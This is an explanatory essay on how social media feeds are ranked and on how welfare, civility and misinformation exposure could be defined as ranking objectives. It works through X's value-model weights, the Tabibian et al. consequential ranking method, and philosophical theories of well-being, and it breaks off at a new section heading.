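# Defining user welfare, civility and misinformation exposure as objectives for content ranking

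## How a feed is ranked and what has to be defined

A feed is the scrolling list of posts, videos or articles that a social media service shows a user. On most large services, software called a recommender system selects and orders the items separately for each user. Engineers build it to maximize a quantity called the ranking objective. On most services this comes mainly from engagement, meaning what users do with a post, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or watching. Researchers, lawmakers and some of the engineers themselves have proposed other aims: the long-term welfare of users, the civility of what they read, and how much false or misleading material they see. Before a system can rank by any of these, someone has to define a procedure for expressing it as a number.

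### From billions of posts to a screenful

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages that most recommender systems share. Moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then searches the remaining items, sometimes billions, for those that might suit the user. This search has to be fast, so it is crude, and it typically keeps between a few hundred and a few thousand items, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). Ranking scores each candidate for this user at this moment. Re-ranking adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole, for instance by spacing out posts on the same topic.

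X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, so outsiders can follow its stages in some detail. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version and found that about 1,700 candidates enter the process for each request. X departs from the scheme by running part of its check for spam and violence after ranking. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code of August 2026, the system picks 50 posts to show 35, so that the check can drop a few without leaving gaps in the feed. In re-ranking, the first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%.

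### The value model

The third stage matters most here. Its core is a formula, the value model, that turns many predictions into one score. The usual form is a weighted sum:

score = w₁·p(click) + w₂·p(reply) + w₃·p(report) + …

Each *p* is the estimated probability that this user will take a given action on seeing this post. A machine-learning model produces the estimate from past behaviour. Each *w* is a weight that people at the company choose. The documentation that X (2026) released in May lists fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting and following the author. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower.

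For years outsiders mostly had to guess at the current weights. On 13 August 2026 X added its working values to the public code, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20 and a report −234. By early December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708, and that of the "not interested" button had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a commentator who follows each release.

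Here are three posts with invented probabilities and three of the August weights (0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −43.2 for "not interested"). The last column shows what happens if the company lowers only the reply weight, to 1.

| Post | p(like) | p(reply) | p("not interested") | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A cousin's wedding photographs | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.207 | 0.127 |
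| B. A stranger's insulting post about an election | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.317 | −0.043 |
| C. An explanation of a local water shortage | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.088 | 0.048 |

Post B scores 0.5 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.09 − 43.2 × 0.004 = 0.04 + 0.45 − 0.173 = 0.317. It ranks first, almost entirely because of the reply term. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, which lowers B's score to 0.238, still ahead of the wedding post. With the reply weight at 1, B drops to last place, even though the predictions about the user are the same in both columns. Before any discount, A and B tie at a reply weight of about 3.4.

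Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put the distinction well: estimating how a user will react is a forecasting task, while setting what each reaction is worth is a judgement by the platform. They also point to a consequence of adding the terms up. A sum makes every reaction exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate. At the August weights, ten extra percentage points of predicted liking make up exactly for one lost point of predicted replying, whatever the like and the reply happened to mean. (Other ways of combining the terms exist, and a later section compares them.)

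*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. Many people missed this after the August release, when they divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also compensate for how common an action is. Reports are so rare that a predicted probability of one in ten thousand, times 234, takes only 0.023 off the score, less than a 5% chance of a like adds. Each weight therefore reflects both how much the company cares about an action and how often the action occurs, so nobody can infer the company's values from the weights alone.

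Ranking systems have recently begun to use language models. X now makes its predictions with a model derived from Grok, its own language model, and says it has dropped every hand-built input. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on similar work at Facebook and Instagram. Designers still have to choose how to weight the predictions, even if language models make them more accurate, and the predictions become harder to inspect. In X's 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen places where the live system relied on a model, service, list or setting that was missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the most opaque.

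The formula can also include signals other than engagement, such as a classifier's estimate of whether a post is insulting or a prediction of how the user would answer a survey question about it. Most large platforms already give substantial weight to some measure of quality, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

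### Four things "maximise" can mean

The common claim that a platform "maximises engagement" is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue an objective.

| Level | What it is | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | A headline figure for the whole company or a large team | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to posts that break the rules |
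| Team goal, 6–12 months | The total effect of a team's changes, against a group of users who did not receive them | Change in daily users, views or quality |
| Launch test, 1–2 weeks | An experiment that informs whether one change goes live | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Term in the value model | A prediction about one user and one post | Probability of a click, estimated quality |

Company goals cover many people over years, while the value model scores one post for one person in a fraction of a second. Between these levels, companies make many of the practical decisions using launch tests. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which is unrelated to the company X, describes a new way of finding candidates at TikTok. In launch tests, the first version raised engagement with the type of content it was built for by 2.4% and had no significant effect on overall engagement. The second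 added a further 1.8% and moved overall engagement by 0.0111%. A test that can detect such a small effect measures engagement very precisely, but the engagement figure doesn't show whether users were better off.

The levels can conflict. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking for clicks alone and began to rank for a mixture of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues recount that clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run. A launch test that counted only clicks would have rejected the change. There is also no reliable way to derive the right weights from the company goal. Experiments long enough to show who stays can cover only a few of the possible settings. Records of ordinary use are far more plentiful, but users who reply a lot differ from the rest in ways that statisticians cannot fully correct for. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus among platforms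 on how to derive the weights.

When a company announces that it now optimises for well-being, the effect on the feed depends on which row of the table it has changed. The feed may stay the same if the company sets a new goal but keeps its old value model. The company may also drop a new term from the value model if it still judges every launch test by clicks.

### Why engagement, and why it is not value

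Engagement became the default for mostly sensible reasons. It costs almost nothing to collect, since users produce it by using the service. Stray and colleagues say that behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than surveys or human ratings. Engagement also suits the business because, as Moehring and colleagues note, a platform that relies on advertising earns more when people spend more time on it, and their activity improves ad targeting.

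Ranking by engagement brings people back. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to return. When Facebook and Instagram ran such an experiment in 2020, time spent fell on average by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. On Twitter, users in a chronological group that dated from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ordinary feeds also used quality scores and many other terms. They show that ranking increases use, but concluding that it increases welfare requires assuming that people use more of what is good for them.

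That assumption fails when people reply because they are furious, or click on an alarming headline to check whether it is true. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress. In 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows attract more engagement, even from people who say afterwards that they did not like them. He called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues disagree because the ranking rewards engaging posts and creators then learn to make more of them. Under either explanation, the number of reactions overstates how much people value these posts.

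*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a study of 715 X users. The researchers asked each user about 19 personal values on a standard scale, then compared the feed of accounts the user followed with the algorithmic feed. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be among those the algorithm amplified. Ziv Epstein, the first author, says of the platforms' choice to rank by engagement, "Engagement is easy to measure." The finding undermines the idea that engagement is a neutral measure of what people want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) similarly argues that a feed with no explicit set of values still favours some values over others. The study does not establish that the clashing posts did harm, since a person may gain from reading an opponent, and Epstein warns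 that a feed built on stated values could merely echo a user's tastes.

### Measuring what nobody can see

The terms for describing this gap come from the social sciences, and a school test illustrates them. Suppose a school wants to know how well its pupils understand arithmetic. Understanding is a construct, something the school wants to measure but cannot observe directly. So the school sets forty sums, allows an hour and counts the right answers. That procedure, including the time limit, is an operational definition. The mark is a proxy, an observable quantity used in place of understanding because the two seem to rise and fall together. Validity is the degree to which the mark measures understanding.

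Stray and colleagues list the standard ways validity can fail. If a maths test contains no fractions, it leaves out part of the construct. If its marks don't match those from other good tests, something is wrong with at least one of the tests. If every sum is set in a long story, the marks partly measure reading. Reliability is separate from validity, since a test may give the same pupil the same wrong mark twice. Once marks decide who moves up a year, teachers begin to teach to the test and marks rise faster than understanding, an effect economists and engineers know as Goodhart's law.

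Feeds have all of these problems. Time spent on a post is a common proxy for interest, but if older people read more slowly, it will overstate how satisfied they are. Creators urge their followers to like and comment because they believe the algorithm rewards it, which is like teaching to the test. Unlike the school, a feed also uses predictions of its proxies. The value model can rank a post high because a user seems likely to reply, even though a reply is only a proxy for something else.

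### What a definition has to settle

Suppose the company in the example decides that post B, the insulting one about the election, should rank lower because it does people no good. The company has to define whether "people" means the reader (who may enjoy a quarrel), the person insulted, or those who never open the app but live with the election's result. It also needs evidence, which might be what users do, what they say when asked, or how trained raters judge the post. These kinds of evidence can conflict, even for the same user at the same time.

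A two-week test may reveal little about long-term user value, which Moehring and colleagues define by the preferences people hold on reflection and with an eye to the future. Any claim of improvement also needs a baseline, because a feed that does better than a chronological one may do worse than last year's ranking or than not using the app at all. The company must then decide how to combine the new measure with the old ones, including how many likes and replies it would give up to spare a user an insult, and whether one user's gain can make up for another's loss.

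Last, someone has to have the authority to answer these questions. At X, the company has had that authority so far. It set the weight for replies at 13.5 in the code it published in 2023 and at 5.0 in the code of August 2026.

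## A complete objective worked through: incivility and misinformation as costs

The objective in *Consequential ranking algorithms and long-term welfare* (Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) answers nearly all of these questions, down to the arithmetic that scores a single comment. The paper treats incivility and misinformation as costs to welfare and trains a ranker to lower them. Trained classifiers and language models have since overtaken its way of scoring comments, but the method is still worth going through because anyone can check the steps by hand and see which judgements went into them.

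### Rankings that shape the next ranking

A ranking can affect later rankings, because comments near the top of a page collect more votes and replies, and the system may then use those votes to rank them again. Tabibian and colleagues describe this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions in sequence. At each step, the system orders a set of items with known features, such as their age or number of votes. Users react, the features change, and the next step begins. The model assumes that users' reactions depend only on the current features and the current order. A revised version of the paper, *On the Design of Consequential Ranking Algorithms* (Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges that this assumption may fail for some choices of features, which makes the model an approximation.

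A run of T steps is called a trajectory. Each trajectory has a cost to welfare, c, which is the sum of the costs at its steps. The theory leaves the content of c open, so a designer can fill in whatever seems harmful. For misinformation, the suggestion is the average number of false posts near the top over time. The new ranker then has to minimise:

expected c + λ × KL(new ranker ‖ old ranker)

Both rankers give each possible order a probability and then draw an order from those probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new ranker's probabilities have moved from the old one's. It is zero when the two rankers behave identically, and it grows as the new one gives more probability to orders that the old one rarely produced. The designer picks λ (lambda), which sets how much a unit of divergence counts relative to a unit of cost.

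The second term stands in for whatever the old ranker was good at, so the designer doesn't need to know what that was. The old ranker might maximise replies or watch time, and the method requires only the probabilities of its rankings. But the objective therefore treats any departure from the old ranking as a loss, whether or not users would miss anything.

### Solving one decision

The formula is easiest to understand with a single step. Call the old probability of order i qᵢ, the new one pᵢ and its cost cᵢ. The new ranker has to minimise:

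Σ pᵢcᵢ + λ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where the pᵢ add up to 1

At the minimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one order to another cannot lower the total. The derivative with respect to pᵢ must therefore be the same for every order:

cᵢ + λ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + λ = constant

Solving for pᵢ gives:

pᵢ = qᵢ × exp(−cᵢ/λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is the old one shrunk by a factor that depends on the cost.

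Suppose a thread has two comments, one of them an insult. The old ranker puts the insult first with probability 0.8, and that order has a cost of 1. The other order has probability 0.2 and a cost of 0. At λ = 1, the 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.294, and the 0.2 stays the same. Dividing both by their sum, 0.494, gives new probabilities of 0.595 and 0.405.

| λ | Insult first | Other comment first |
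|---|---|---|
| Old ranker | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

At λ = 1 the insult still comes first more often than not, and the two orders become equally likely only when λ falls to about 0.72. A ranker that never put the insult first would have a cost of zero but a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61. At λ = 1 its total would therefore be 1.61, compared with 0.8 for keeping the old ranker and 0.70 for the best compromise.

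Doubling every cost has the same effect as halving λ, so nobody can tell whether a λ of 1 is strict or lax without knowing the scale of the costs. The rule also multiplies the old probabilities, so an order the old ranker never produced keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

The same form holds for longer sequences, except that the cost of an order includes the expected cost of everything that follows from it. (The solution in the body of the 2019 paper omits λ, but the procedure in its appendix includes it.) To apply the rule directly, a designer can draw many trajectories from the old ranker and resample them with weights of exp(−c/λ). This quickly becomes impractical as λ falls, because the old ranker rarely produces the trajectories that the new one should favour.

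Tabibian and colleagues therefore also train a simpler ranker, a Plackett–Luce model, to approximate the solution. It gives every item a score, which in their experiments is a weighted sum of the item's features, with the weights learned in training. It draws the top item with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then draws the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. This is close to the value model of the previous section with some randomness added.

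The first test of the method was a simulation with ten posts at a time and thirty steps. Half the posts had a 60% chance of being misinformation and the other half a 10% chance. Half the posts were also viral. The old ranker put the most shared posts in the top three places. The new one reduced misinformation in those places without a significant loss of shares. It demoted posts most when they were both viral and likely to be misinformation, as a ranker that looks ahead should.

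The formula for shares in the 2019 paper has a problem, though. As printed, it gives a post a bonus that rises with its position number, and because position 1 is the top, posts lower down gain more. The 2020 version reverses the term. The problem may be only a printing error, but it affects the one kind of test in which rankings could influence the users.

### The Reddit test

For real data, the group used comments posted on Reddit's politics board between October 2007 and May 2015. They kept link submissions with more than 10 and fewer than 60 comments, which left 3,173 submissions and 68,016 comments. They trained the ranker on 1,973 submissions and tested it on the other 1,200. Each new comment counted as one time step, at which the ranker ordered the ten latest comments. The cost of a step was the sum of the scores of the comments in the top six places. One set of experiments scored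 comments for incivility and the other for unreliability.

Tabibian and colleagues had no access to Reddit's own ranking algorithm, so the old ranker was a simple one that favoured the newest comments. The "immediate utility" that the new ranker had to preserve was how recent the top comment was, and it did not include engagement. They report that the trained rankers cut the costs by up to 30% while staying close to newest-first order.

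A result in an appendix casts doubt on that second part. In the misinformation experiment, rankers that diverged more from the old one did better on recency, the old ranker's own measure. The researchers infer that the old ranker was not optimal. If so, divergence from it is a poor measure of what users lose.

The larger limitation is that the test used recorded conversations. Even if the new ranker moved an insult from first place to ninth, the next comment in the data stayed the same. Tabibian and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes their estimate conservative, because earlier studies found that people who see uncivil comments are more likely to write them. They may well be right, but this test cannot show it. When rankings don't affect what comes next, planning ahead has no benefit, and the long-term problem becomes a series of separate one-step problems like the one above.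 The 30% measures how far a ranker can clear high-scoring comments out of six places in ten. It would take a live experiment to find out whether the conversations would have become more civil.

The 2020 version drops the 30% figure. It counts only the top comment out of five and adds a "greedy" ranker for comparison, which subtracts a penalty in fixed proportion to a comment's score. Tabibian and colleagues found that their trained ranker gave a better trade-off between cost and recency than the greedy one. Both rankers weight the same few features, so on recorded data the trained ranker's advantage must come from better weights rather than from predicting what users will do.

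The newest-first ranker in that version started from an average cost of 0.026 for incivility and 0.038 for misinformation, on scores from 0 to 1. Comments with high scores were rare, as Tabibian and colleagues note, so there was little to remove. Whether the right material was removed depends on how accurate the scores are.

### What counted as uncivil

The scoring rule for incivility is in an appendix. A program called Pattern gives each comment a grammatical mood and a polarity from −1 (very negative words) to 1 (very positive words). If the polarity is negative and the mood is indicative (a statement) or imperative (a command), the incivility score is the polarity without its minus sign. Otherwise the score is zero.

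Pattern gets the polarity from a word list. Its documentation, *pattern-en.html* in the free operating system Debian, describes the list as adjectives that are frequent in product reviews. The polarity of a sentence is the average polarity of the listed words it contains. The method is about 75% accurate at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The list, in Debian's *en-sentiment.xml*, also has some nouns and swear words, and it explains most of the scores that the researchers give as examples.

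| Example comment | Incivility score | Listed word and its polarity |
|---|---|---|
| A proverb about lying | 0.0 | |
| A complaint about "your bigoted stupid ideas" | 0.1 | |
| An obscene demand that a "warmongering profiteer" die | 0.4 | "fuck", −0.4 |
| "Crap? Or pap. Take your pick." | 0.8 | "crap", −0.8 |
| "i blame the evil KOCH BROTHERS!" | 1.0 | "evil", −1.0 |

The highest-scoring example in Tabibian and colleagues' paper contains no foul language, although they comment that high scores typically go with it. The example is a political complaint about two industrialists who funded conservative causes, and it scores more than twice as high as an obscene death wish. The complaint about "stupid ideas" probably has such a low incivility score because the same sentence contains the word "popular", which raises the sentence's average.

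The word list leads to worse results than those in the table. "False" has a polarity of −0.4, so the sentence "That claim is false" would score 0.4, as much as the death wish. "Cruel" has a polarity of −1.0, so a sober report of cruel treatment in a prison could get the maximum score. A ranker that minimised this cost would push down people who correct errors or report abuses along with people who insult each other. Pushing down corrections would also work against the misinformation objective.

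The rule about moods also exempts other uncivil comments. Debian's copy of the documentation gives "I hope it rains" as an example of the subjunctive, and treats sentences with "would" or "could" as conditional. Under that scheme, neither "I hope you die a horrible death" nor "You would have to be an idiot to believe this" is penalized. The researchers give no reason for exempting these moods. Pattern also comes with a list of 350 English swear words, which the score does not use.

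In the terms of the school test, the score leaves out part of the construct and also measures something else. It captures how negatively a comment evaluates its subject, and on a politics board many subjects deserve a negative evaluation. It cannot register whether the target is another user, a senator or a famine. (Later classifiers learn from readers' judgements of whole comments, and have faults of their own.)

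### What counted as misinformation

A comment's unreliability score depends only on its links and is the average score of the domains they point to. To score domains, the researchers combined public data from two American fact-checking sites, PolitiFact and Snopes, to get verdicts on 17,804 web pages across 4,540 domains, such as pbs.org. A page counts as 1 if its verdict is "false" or one of a few similar labels, −1 if it is "true" or "mostly true", and 0 otherwise. A domain's score is the average over its pages. A domain with three false pages and one true page, for example, would score (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

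The data has fewer than four pages per domain on average, so one verdict can change a domain's score a lot. Examples in the 2019 paper include aids.gov at 0.0, pbs.org at 0.26, breitbart.com at 0.56 and lifeisajoke.com at 1.0. The positive score for PBS, the American public broadcaster, means that more of its pages in the data were labelled "false" than "true".

The origin of the data may explain this. The data set is called "rumor-citation", and *Rumor Detection on Social Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists its Snopes and PolitiFact parts as collections of rumours, meaning claims with a verdict, not ratings of publishers. A page that reported a false rumour, or even refuted it, could have inherited the verdict on the rumour. Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that look doubtful, so the pages are hardly a fair sample of what a broadcaster publishes.

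The written definition also appears to contain a slip. It sets a comment's score to the average for its domains "if the average is negative and zero otherwise". But false pages count as +1, so a negative average means the domains are mostly reliable. Taken literally, the rule would give comments with reliable links a negative score, which is a bonus, and comments that link to lifeisajoke.com a score of zero. The example scores are positive, so the researchers almost certainly meant "positive". The phrase may have come from the definition of the incivility score, where it would be correct because negative polarity is the bad case. The 2020 version repeats the wording.

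Even with the sign corrected, a comment gets a score of zero if it has no link or if its domain is missing from the data. A comment that invents a statistic and cites nothing therefore gets no penalty, while one that supports a true statement with a PBS report gets a penalty of 0.26. If users learned how the ranking worked, they would have a reason to stop citing sources. Later measures of misinformation exposure handle this differently, but all need some rule for content that nobody has rated.

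### The judgements inside the formula

Tabibian and colleagues present c as an arbitrary cost that depends on the application. Before they could run the Reddit test, they had to make at least the following choices.

| Choice | What they did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Places that count | Top six of ten in 2019, top one of five in 2020 | In the 2019 test an insult in seventh place is free |
| Weight of each place | The same for all six | Moving an insult from first to sixth place gains nothing |
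| Adding up comments | A plain sum | Six comments at 0.1 cost as much as one at 0.6 |
| Averaging over time | One step per new comment | An insult that tops a quiet thread all night counts once, however many people read it |
| Horizon T | The length of one thread | Anything that happens to users afterwards is left out |
| Exchange rate λ | A range of values, from 0 to 10 in 2019 | Somebody still has to choose one |
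| Baseline | Newest-first order | Any departure from it counts as a loss |
| Missing data | Unrated means harmless | Unsupported claims cost less than some well-sourced ones |
| Lowest score | Zero | Kind comments and reliable links earn no credit |

Some of these are reasonable simplifications for a proof of concept. For instance, readers look mostly at the top of a page, and a cut-off is a simple way to allow for that. But each one also reflects a judgment about what matters. With a plain sum, sparing readers one vicious comment scored at 0.6 counts the same as sparing them six mildly sour ones scored at 0.1 each. A designer who disagreed could square the scores before adding them. The vicious comment would then add 0.36 to the total and the six mild ones only 0.06 together, so the ranker would concentrate on the worst cases.

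The horizon, T, matters most for the claim in the paper's title. Tabibian and colleagues point out that longer-term consequences need a larger T. In the Reddit data, T is the number of comments in a thread, and they give its median as 17. "Long-term" here therefore means until the end of one conversation, which may last only an afternoon.

Running separate experiments also avoided having to weigh incivility against misinformation. The two scores have no common unit, since the incivility score is an average over adjectives and the misinformation score is an average over verdicts.

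Nothing in c refers to a particular person either. The model assumes for simplicity that all users see the same ranking, so an insult has the same cost whoever reads it. Users' moods, survey answers and later behaviour don't affect c. In a footnote to the 2020 version, Tabibian and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one can measure only "a welfare proxy", but they call it welfare "for brevity".

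## What "welfare" can mean, and which measure each meaning supports

Tabibian and colleagues could leave the cost c unspecified because their mathematics works with any cost, but a company that wants the cost to reflect welfare has to decide what welfare is. Philosophers usually call it well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses to mean how well a person's life is going for that person. A donation to charity may be morally good and help others without being good for the donor.

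Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (1984), and philosophers still commonly use this division. The three kinds define welfare as pleasure and the absence of pain, as getting what one wants, and as having certain things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

Suppose a user, Ruth, watches two hours of distressing war news every night. She feels worse for it, but she says that following the war matters to her. She has also tried two other feeds for a month each. One opens with a 20-minute summary of the war and then shows ordinary posts, and the other has no war news. The results below are invented.

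| | Full coverage | Summary | No war news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mood from 9 pm to midnight, from −5 to 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Her ranking of the feeds at 9 pm | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Her ranking that morning, for the same evening | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Right answers in a 20-question quiz on the war | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| Hours of sleep | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |

### Pleasure and pain

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham thought the value of an experience depended on how intense it was and how long it lasted. *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, by the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, matches hedonism with experience sampling, in which researchers ask people how they feel at various moments of ordinary life. With the full coverage, Ruth's three hours at −2 total −6, compared with +3 with no war news, so a ranker with this objective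 would remove the war from her feed.

Parfit denies the calculation's assumption that pleasure is a single thing that a mood scale can capture. He argues that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive feeling, only the fact that people want these experiences while they have them. On what he calls Preference-Hedonism, one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. Sigmund Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, and on this view his choice gave him the better state of mind. Ruth may likewise prefer a troubled, attentive evening to a cheerful one. The company would then have to ask which evening she would rather experience, because it could not determine this from her mood score of −2.

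The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life without her knowing they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as feel as if they were doing them. A feed could similarly show a reader a false report of a ceasefire. If the report improved her mood and she never learned it was false, a hedonist would have to count it as a benefit to her. Mood sampling therefore registers misinformation as a harm only if it makes people feel worse.

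Hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who lose themselves in activities they value for their own sake. Even if only pleasure counted, people would therefore benefit from caring about real achievements, which could explain why the experience machine repels them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as the strongest defence of hedonism and criticises quick dismissals of hedonism based on the machine. The reply weakens that reaction as evidence against hedonism, but it gives a company no reason to want the invented ceasefire in Ruth's feed unless the company already accepts hedonism.

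Bentham's way of adding up pleasures also implies that an oyster's faint pleasures, if they lasted long enough, would outweigh eighty years of a fulfilling human life. Likewise, enough mildly amusing clips could outweigh anything else a feed might offer. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by ranking some pleasures as higher in quality, as judged by people who had experienced both kinds. Critics have long objected that if something other than pleasantness makes those pleasures better, the theory is no longer hedonism.

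### Satisfied desires

Economists moved from defining welfare as pleasure to defining it as satisfied desire, largely because pleasure is private and hard to compare between people, while anyone can observe what people choose. A ranker that counts every video watched as a satisfied desire also infers welfare from choices. Judged by Ruth's evening choices, the full coverage is best.

Momentary desires, however, are an unreliable guide to welfare. Hersch points out in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that a person can want a food she is allergic to. Adding up all the desires of a lifetime can also mislead. Parfit imagines an injection that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The drug gives no pleasure, but you have a free lifetime supply, so you can satisfy the desire at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the desire has a strength of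 10 and your standing regret at being an addict has a strength of 3. You would gain 7 points a day, but few people would think their lives had improved. A feed that gave its users a strong urge to check it, and satisfied the urge every time, would also score well on this measure.

Ignoring all desires that people would rather not have is too broad a fix, as Parfit shows. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire for it to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire. If that desire didn't count, great pain could not be bad for anyone. In a feed, the rule could exclude a harassed user's wish for the messages to stop.

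Parfit finds it more plausible to count only "global" desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. To learn Ruth's global desires, a company would ask how she wants to spend her evenings this winter instead of whether she wants the next video. Her morning choice, which favours the summary, is probably closer to a global desire than her evening choice. Life satisfaction questions also come close, since they ask people to judge how their lives are going overall.

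Ruth's statement that the war news matters to her is harder to interpret. In an example of Parfit's, he meets a stranger who is thought to be dying, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it, Parfit's desire is fulfilled, but it isn't plausible that his own life has gone better. On what he calls the Success Theory, only desires about one's own life count toward one's welfare. Ruth may want the war to end, or she may want to be a person who doesn't look away. Only the second desire is about her life, and a survey question about whether a post "matters" doesn't distinguish between the two.

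Reflective wants still depend on what a person knows and is used to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an orphan raised from early childhood to be a monk can leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what either life would be like, although he might have been better off outside. Philosophers and economists call wants adaptive preferences when they shrink to fit what people have or think they can get. A user who has only seen feeds full of insults may stop minding them, and her satisfaction would then rise although nothing had improved. A feed can also create wants, which is one reason to run experiments for months. But some changes in wants are learning, as when Ruth, after a month with the summary, may have discovered that she didn't need the footage.

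Adaptation also makes it risky to judge an option by asking people afterwards whether they are glad they got it. Parfit imagines staying home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. He would never have regretted going to the party either. If the absence of regret proved that an option was better, each would be better than the other. He proposes comparing how strong the preferences would have been. If he would have been mildly glad of the party and is very glad of *King Lear*, then reading was better for him. A company that tests two feeds on two groups may find both groups content. It would then have to compare how content they are, which assumes that both groups use the scale in the same way.

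A more demanding version counts what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of every course open to them. No survey can measure that, but letting Ruth try all three feeds is a rough substitute. Her conflicting choices may also not reflect a consistent set of wants. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) discusses the economist Robert Sugden's criticism that most behavioural welfare economics relies on hidden preferences and an inner rational agent.

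According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory is also limited in that only satisfying a desire that someone actually has can benefit her. If the company gives Ruth the summary because she would want it if she were better informed, even though she doesn't want it now, it is in effect deciding that the summary is good for her regardless of what she wants.

Even a fully informed person's desires may not determine what is good for her. John Rawls imagined a person whose great desire is to count blades of grass, and in later versions she is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her. Others conclude that wanting something doesn't make it worth doing. People want to write a great novel, for example, because they already think it worth doing. Defenders of the desire theory could reply that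 no real, well-informed person has desires like the grass counter's. Parfit considers this reply inadequate, because anyone who admits that the imagined life would be bad for her has already given up the theory. He is right about the theory, but a company that needs only a proxy for welfare could accept one that fails only in cases that never arise.

### A list of goods

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of dignity. On this view, the invented ceasefire would harm Ruth even if she enjoyed it and never learned the truth.

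A ranker built on this idea could use quiz scores to measure knowledge, along with sleep records and reports of time spent with friends. Sleep belongs among the measures even if it is only a means to other goods. According to Alexandrova, psychologists who study flourishing mostly ask people to report on their own competence, relationships, achievements and sense of meaning. The evidence is therefore often less objective than the theory.

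The list also needs weights. Suppose only knowledge and sleep count. With the full coverage, Ruth gets two more right answers than with the summary but sleeps an hour less, so the full coverage is better for her only if a right answer is worth more than 30 minutes of sleep. With the summary, she gets nine more right answers than with the feed without war news but sleeps half an hour less, so the summary is better if a right answer is worth more than about 3 minutes and 20 seconds of sleep. The summary is the best of the three at any value between those two. That range is wide, so the company could decide here without agreeing on an exact weight.

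Critics call such theories elitist, because they imply that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. One reply is that a theory of what is good for people does not entitle anyone to force it on them, and that the list can include running one's own life. Another reply combines the theories. Parfit suggests that knowledge may have little or no value to someone who does not want it, and that pleasure in many kinds of object may also have no value. On his suggestion, what is good for someone is to have knowledge, love or beauty while strongly wanting them.

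A weighted sum cannot represent this combination. If a post scores 1 for knowledge and 0 for how much Ruth wants that knowledge, its total under the combined view should be 0. Multiplying the scores gives 0, but adding them gives 1.

### When choices conflict

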